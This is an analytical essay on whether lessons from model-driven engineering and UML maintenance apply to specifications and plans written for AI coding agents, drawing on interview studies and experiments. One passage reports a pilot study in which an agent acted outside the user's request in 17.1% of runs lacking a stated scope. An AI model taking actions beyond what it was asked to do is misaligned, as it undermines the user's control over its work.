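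Double maintenance, the leading complaint, best explains why so many teams let their diagrams go out of date. The people who kept using UML had largely avoided it. Petre's selective users discarded their diagrams before maintenance became a burden, and those who generated code used the diagram as the program's source. Teams that kept detailed diagrams beside hand-written code had to keep both up to date.

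More teams didn't generate their code from diagrams because, outside a narrow domain, a diagram needed almost as much detail as the program. Poor tools and weak organisational support made every approach more expensive and probably decided the outcome at some companies. No study compared similar teams with and without MDE, so this ranking of causes depends on patterns across interviews and surveys.

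### Descriptions that did necessary work

These cases suggest that people keep a description accurate when they need it to do their work, and neglect it when updating it is an extra task with no immediate benefit. General Motors kept using its diagrams because the cars' software came from them. Petre's selective users kept drawing diagrams because doing so helped them think and talk, even though they discarded each one soon afterwards.

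A fairer test of whether a description is needed is to ask in advance what would go wrong if it were inaccurate. If "needed" meant only that people had kept the description, the pattern would be circular. At General Motors, an error in a diagram would become an error in the code, and engineers could discover it during testing. An error in a diagram drawn afterwards for an auditor would not change the product. A contract might require people to keep that diagram for years, but they would have little reason to correct it.

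A language or document could be necessary and still be hard to maintain. One interviewee warned that a domain-specific language needs maintenance, tools and training, and that the cost keeps growing until a company can no longer accept it. Engineers at General Motors had trouble keeping their requirements documents consistent with the diagrams, even though the documents mattered to them.

If the pattern holds, a neglected description will improve when people start using it for a practical task, as Munich Re's architecture documents did once the company used them in its nightly checks.

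## How far the modelling evidence applies to AI agents

Companies kept software models accurate when they generated their products from them, but often neglected models kept alongside hand-written code. An agent's plan is also kept alongside the work it describes, so people may neglect it too, although plans and software models differ in ways that affect this prediction.

### Writing got cheaper, but reading didn't

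Software models took skilled people a long time to write. Agarwal and colleagues point out that an agent can draft a specification in minutes, and agents drafted most of the specifications their interviewees used. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites a study at BMW in which AI turned written feature requests into test scenarios in under five minutes. People there often reported saving a full day's work per feature.

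Someone still has to read the diagram an agent drafts. Suppose a diagram takes a person eight hours to draw and half an hour to read. If an agent drafts it in five minutes, the total time falls by more than 90%, but reading's share of it rises from 6% to 86%, so anyone who wants to save more time will be tempted to skip the reading.

Most of the ordinary users Agarwal and colleagues interviewed read only parts of the specifications or had other agents review them. Those who read them in full usually worked in organisations where several colleagues reviewed specifications together. In 266 public projects, 98.3% of specification files had a single recorded author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the comments on particular lines. People may have discussed these files elsewhere, but the public record shows little human review.

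Drawing diagrams also made developers think, which is why some of those Petre studied kept doing it. A person can get the same benefit from an agent's draft if she answers the agent's questions and corrects its mistakes. If she only skims the draft, one misunderstanding can end up in the specification, the code and the tests, because the same agent may write all three.

Because AI agents can draft descriptions with little effort, the lesson from model-driven engineering (MDE) about the effort of producing and updating them applies less. There is more reason to worry that people will approve descriptions they haven't understood.

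### Plans that anyone can edit but no tool can check

The shop owner can change a sentence without learning a modelling language, which removes one obstacle to MDE. But a formal language lets software find certain gaps. For example, the sentence "Customers can enter a discount code" doesn't specify how many codes an order may have. A text editor won't flag that omission, but a modelling tool could block code generation until someone specified the number. Böckeler counts this help with writing valid, complete and consistent descriptions among the things people lose when they switch to ordinary language.

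Formal checks also had limits. A tool could detect that a diagram lacked a number, but not that the owner had forgotten her rule about reusing codes.

*IdeaAMBIG* (2026) measured how much missing information matters when an AI model turns written research ideas into code. Each of 50 specifications had a known gap. When the researchers filled the gaps, the share of programs that passed every test rose from 45% to 85%. But the researchers already knew what was missing and how to fix it, whereas a person reviewing a plan would have to find that out. The researchers also warn that a program can pass the tests without using the intended method.

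Ordinary language also lets people mix decisions meant to last with short-lived details. Makers of specification tools generally advise users to describe what the software should do, not how. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that 77.6% of specifications include implementation detail anyway. Of these, 75% name details such as classes, functions, file locations or library versions, which go out of date quickly. Interviewees added such details when they didn't trust the agent to work them out, so better models may reduce the need for them.

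This difference weakens the objection that software models were too hard for most people to write. But it also makes incomplete descriptions a bigger problem than they were in MDE, because software can detect fewer of the gaps.

### Different results from the same plan

When a company fixes a fault in a code generator's rules, the correction applies to every product. But testing an agent's work on one checkout gives much less assurance about its work on the next one.

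Böckeler saw this variation when she used Tessl to generate code several times from the same specification, even though it described only one file and the agent had relatively little to interpret. She could make the results more repeatable by adding detail, but this reminded her how hard it is to write a complete specification.

Results can vary even more between agents. A second paper from Grynets's group, *Specification Portability Across LLM Development Agents* (Grynets, Ilchuk and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a specification made with one tool works in another. The task was to convert database scripts from Oracle to PostgreSQL. When Google's Gemini worked directly from a specification made with Amazon's Kiro, only 2.33% of its scripts were valid SQL, and a second run confirmed the failure. Gemini did much better when the researchers had the specification rewritten. The failure with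 the original specification was the worst replicated case, so it shows how badly a transfer can go rather than what usually happens.

Different code from the same specification isn't always a fault. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026) describes a 926-word specification for a simple coding agent. Claude Code built the agent from it, that agent built another from the same text, and both satisfied the specification. Likewise, the shop owner won't care if two versions of her checkout code are organised differently, but she will care if one of them applies the discount to the delivery charge.

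Model-driven engineering could succeed only if people trusted the generator. An AI agent can produce different results from the same plan, which strengthens the warning against treating a plan as a substitute for checking the program.

### Plans that last for one task

Many teams had to maintain a software model for as long as the product existed, while an agent's plan may be useful for only an hour. This is the strongest reason to doubt that MDE's maintenance problems will recur. Someone who discards the plan when the task is finished behaves like Petre's selective users, who stopped updating a diagram once it no longer helped them.

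Teams disagree about whether to discard specifications. Agarwal and colleagues found three habits among their interviewees:

- Some kept one specification for each feature and updated it as the software changed.
- Some wrote a new specification for every change and kept the old ones as a record.
- A few discarded specifications after the work was done and kept important decisions elsewhere, such as in tests.

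In the public projects, 81.5% of specification files had only one recorded commit. This figure exaggerates how rarely people revise them, because it misses changes made before someone moved or renamed a file, and it includes many records of past changes, which nobody needs to revise. Still, it suggests most of these files aren't descriptions that people maintain for years.

A short-lived plan also loses one of MDE's main benefits. General Motors could spend years improving its generator and descriptions because it reused them across many cars. The owner can't spread the work of writing a precise checkout plan over hundreds of checkouts. The maintenance warning therefore applies less to disposable plans, but there is also less reason to put effort into formal languages and strict checks for them.

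### Agents that work outside code

Most of the evidence from MDE concerns software, where people can inspect or test the finished program and compare it with its description, even years later. Agents also send emails, book travel and place orders. If the owner's agent negotiates a price with a supplier, the result is an agreement and perhaps a changed relationship. She can check the agreed price against her plan, but she needs a record of the conversation to find out whether the agent made a promise she had ruled out.

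Some work outside programming does leave files. Of the nine pieces of work that Abdo and Brom studied, five were books, a research dossier or a research paper. The workflow's file check worked for documents as well as code, but it covered only the folder that held the finished work, so it couldn't detect a change elsewhere or an unwanted email.

Limits set beforehand matter more when people can't rely on inspecting the result. Abdo and Brom cite a pilot study with 76 pairs of scenarios, in which Claude Code ran GLM-4.6. The agent acted outside the request in 17.1% of runs without a statement of what it was and wasn't allowed to do, and in none when the prompt ended with one. This supports writing limits into plans, although the study tested only one agent and model on harmless tasks.

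Round-trip consistency means little once an agent has sent an email, because editing the plan won't change the message and there is no program to regenerate. This removes much of the maintenance problem. Experience with model-driven engineering gives little guidance here, and a complete record of the agent's actions has to serve the purpose that finished code serves in programming.

### Three levels of spec-driven development

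Spec-driven development is the closest modern equivalent of MDE, but the term covers several practices. Böckeler distinguishes three levels by what happens to the specification after the first version of the code is written. Each level shares a different problem with MDE.

| Level | How people use the specification | Main problem inherited from MDE |
|---|---|---|
| Spec-first | They write it before the code, use it for the task and then stop maintaining it | It goes out of date, which matters if someone later relies on it |
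| Spec-anchored | They keep it and update it alongside the code | They have two descriptions to maintain |
| Spec-as-source | They edit only the specification, and AI writes the code | The specification may need almost as much detail as the program |

An ordinary agent plan is spec-first. It becomes spec-anchored if the owner keeps it as the current description of her checkout, and spec-as-source if she stops allowing direct changes to the code.

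The choice of tool doesn't determine the level. Böckeler considered Kiro mostly spec-first in 2025, and *The Spec Growth Engine* describes Kiro's specifications as deleted after a feature ships. But Agarwal and colleagues describe Kiro as keeping one specification per feature and updating it. The tool may have changed, or teams may use it differently. GitHub's Spec Kit lets each team decide.

In *Spec-Driven Development: From Code to Contract*, Piskala (2026) calls the spec-anchored level the "sweet spot" for most software in regular use. Piskala proposes deriving tests from the specification and running them whenever the code changes, so that a test fails when the two disagree. This gives the specification a practical use, as Munich Re's nightly checks did for its architecture documents. Like those checks, the tests can't show whether the code or the specification is wrong.

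The people Agarwal and colleagues interviewed mostly described checks at the end of a task, not over the following months. Some built their own later checks, which cost a lot to run and were unreliable when agents ran them. One tool maker's checking command worked only about half the time. AI-written updates may make the spec-anchored level easier to maintain than UML diagrams were, but somebody must still notice and settle disagreements.

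### Böckeler's worry about specifications as source

The spec-as-source level avoids double maintenance, as code generation did at General Motors. But Böckeler thinks model-driven development never succeeded for business applications because its descriptions were at an awkward level of abstraction and it added too much overhead and too many constraints. AI removes some of this burden, since people no longer need a special language or a custom code generator. However, the output is less predictable, and people get less help finding gaps in the spec.

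She worries that spec-as-source, and perhaps even spec-anchored development, could have the disadvantages of both approaches: "Inflexibility and non-determinism." The shop owner could keep adding rules about rounding, the order of discounts and refunds, and the agent might still misread one. The owner would then be doing much of the work of programming without the reliability of a compiler.

Böckeler poses this as a question, based on her experience and a trial of an early version of Tessl. The result Monperrus reports suggests the approach can work for a small, familiar kind of program. It doesn't show whether people can keep a large program running this way for years.

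### Cabot's proposal for "vibe modeling"

One reply to Böckeler is to use AI to write the software model and leave the code to an ordinary generator. Cabot (2025), in *Vibe Modeling*, proposes this process:

1. A person describes the software she wants, and an AI agent turns her description into a software model.
2. They discuss and correct the model. A modelling expert can join in if the software is complex or the stakes are high.
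3. Once the model is good enough, a conventional generator turns it into code by fixed rules.

The unpredictable work then happens before the person approves the model. Cabot argues that people who can't program will find a model much easier to check than code, and that they won't need to check the code each time if the generator is sound. Approval would mean more than it does for an ordinary agent plan, because the approved model determines the program.

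Cabot supports the proposal with an argument and a working connection between an AI agent and a modelling tool, but not with an experiment. The weakest part is the claim that non-programmers can check models. Some of Petre's interviewees had clients who refused to approve UML diagrams that they couldn't understand. In *The Case for Vibe Modeling* (2026), students rated AI-made software models as useful for understanding AI-written code, but worried that the models might contain made-up details, oversimplify or lack context. Much of a class diagram's purpose is to show how its parts relate, and Cabot notes that AI models still have trouble identifying those relationships.

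The generator is a limitation too, because it can produce only what its rules cover. Calamo and colleagues used a generator, Merlin, which builds a working Java application from diagrams of its classes and states, but without any of the business logic. For the shop, Merlin could produce orders and discount codes, but the rule that discounts don't apply to delivery would have to come from somewhere else. Cabot's method deals with unpredictable output by accepting more of the old inflexibility of fixed rules.

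Calamo and colleagues try a different combination, in which Merlin first produces the application and AI agents then rewrite it for modern web technology. Tests derived from the original diagrams check that the new version still matches them. The researchers consider their preliminary results on eight projects encouraging. However, the projects had unusually good descriptions, which teachers had refined over more than ten years of use with students. The tests also cover only what is in the diagrams, so they wouldn't detect a wrong discount.

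In *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), people write only a model of the requirements. AI agents produce the rest, including a project-specific modelling language and a model of the system's behaviour. Other software can then prove properties of this behaviour, such as that the system never gets stuck. In a study with six participants, development was 10 to 15 times faster than modelling by hand.

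That saves a lot of work that used to require specialists, but the engineer still has to write the requirements carefully, splitting complicated ones into single statements and marking which words are general concepts and which are particular examples. Proving that a system never gets stuck also doesn't prove that it does what its users want.

*Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (Alenezi, 2026) argues more broadly that AI strengthens the case for writing specifications first. Its reasons are that AI models work better when given clear limits than when left to infer them, and that deciding what to build becomes more of the work once producing code takes little effort. Alenezi accepts that specifications may not be worth the effort of writing and maintaining them for simple projects. The paper cites a 73% reduction in security defects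 and a halving of time to market, but these figures come from enterprise case studies, and the paper collects no new data.

Together, these proposals make a good case that AI reduces the work of drawing models and building tools. They don't show that it removes the work of deciding what the software should do or checking that the description is right.

### Experiments on writing a specification first

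Few experiments compare spec-driven development with giving the agent the task directly. The largest, *SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026), had agents recreate 200 existing command-line programs. The agents could run each program and read its documentation, but couldn't see its code. In the direct version, one agent explored the program and wrote the replacement. In the spec-first version, one agent explored the program and wrote a specification, and a second agent wrote the code from it. The table shows the average share of hidden tests that the new programs passed.

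| Model | Direct | Specification first | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.7% | 40.8% | 48% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 27.5% | 31.4% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 39.1% | 41.8% | 51% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.0% | 65.1% | 130% |

The paper reports improvements of 6.9% to 21.3% relative to the direct results, or about three to seven percentage points. The gains are consistent across all four models and unlikely to be due to chance.

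The gains may come from the extra exploration rather than the specification. Chen and colleagues point out that the direct agents stopped long before reaching their limits, so raising those limits wouldn't have helped. But they didn't test a direct agent that had to explore more before it started coding, or one that got a second attempt for the same money.

They also examined 50 failed tests from the spec-first runs. In 52% of these, the specification was correct and complete, but the code didn't follow it. In another 40%, the specification was incomplete, wrong or too vague. So even a perfect reviewer of the specification could have addressed at most 40% of these failures.

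Nobody reviewed the specifications in this experiment, and the existing program gave a correct answer to every question about what the new one should do. The shop owner's agent can't run her future checkout to find out whether customers may reuse a code.

*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) tested the effect of shortening an existing specification. Kimi K3 attempted five bug-fixing tasks in 2,700 runs, with descriptions ranging from a full Spec Kit-style specification to the raw output of a failing test. Some runs also included the solution, as a check on the method. Reducing the full specification to a short user story raised the cost of a run by 29.7% but had no clear effect on how often the agent fixed the bug. The agent solved four of the five tasks at least 98% of the time, so the success rate could not have changed much.

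The figures also exclude the cost of writing and reading the specification. This is one reason specifications saved money here but increased costs in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, which included the cost of the agent that wrote them.

Concrete examples seemed to help more than general statements. Agents took 7% more turns without examples of what should happen in particular cases, while removing the written success criteria made no measurable difference. With the model set to think briefly, describing the task with raw test output cost least on four of the five tasks. The owner might therefore help her agent more by writing "a £19.99 order with a 10% code costs £17.99 before delivery" than by asking for accurate discounts.

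Other studies provide less evidence about the choice between specifications and direct prompts. *Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026) reports 128 runs on 32 features, but it compares Spec Kit with a version that has extra checks. Those checks raised an AI judge's rating by 0.15 on a scale from 1 to 5. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes a four-month trial of Spec Kit with 14 engineers that was not designed as a controlled experiment.

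A team whose Reddit post Agarwal and colleagues quote also made a less formal comparison. The team's spec-driven runs usually used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) and took about twice as long. After months of using specifications, the team "couldn't prove it improved the code". The interviewees who found agents more reliable with specifications couldn't tell how much of the gain came from improvements in the models.

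The evidence is thin, and none of these experiments measures what happens when a person reads and corrects the specification. Agarwal and colleagues suggest a test that would help explain any benefit. One group would write a specification and give it to the agent, a second would write one but withhold it, and a third would write none. If the first two groups did equally well, the benefit would come from making people think about what they want. If only the first group did better, the benefit would come from giving the agent the text.
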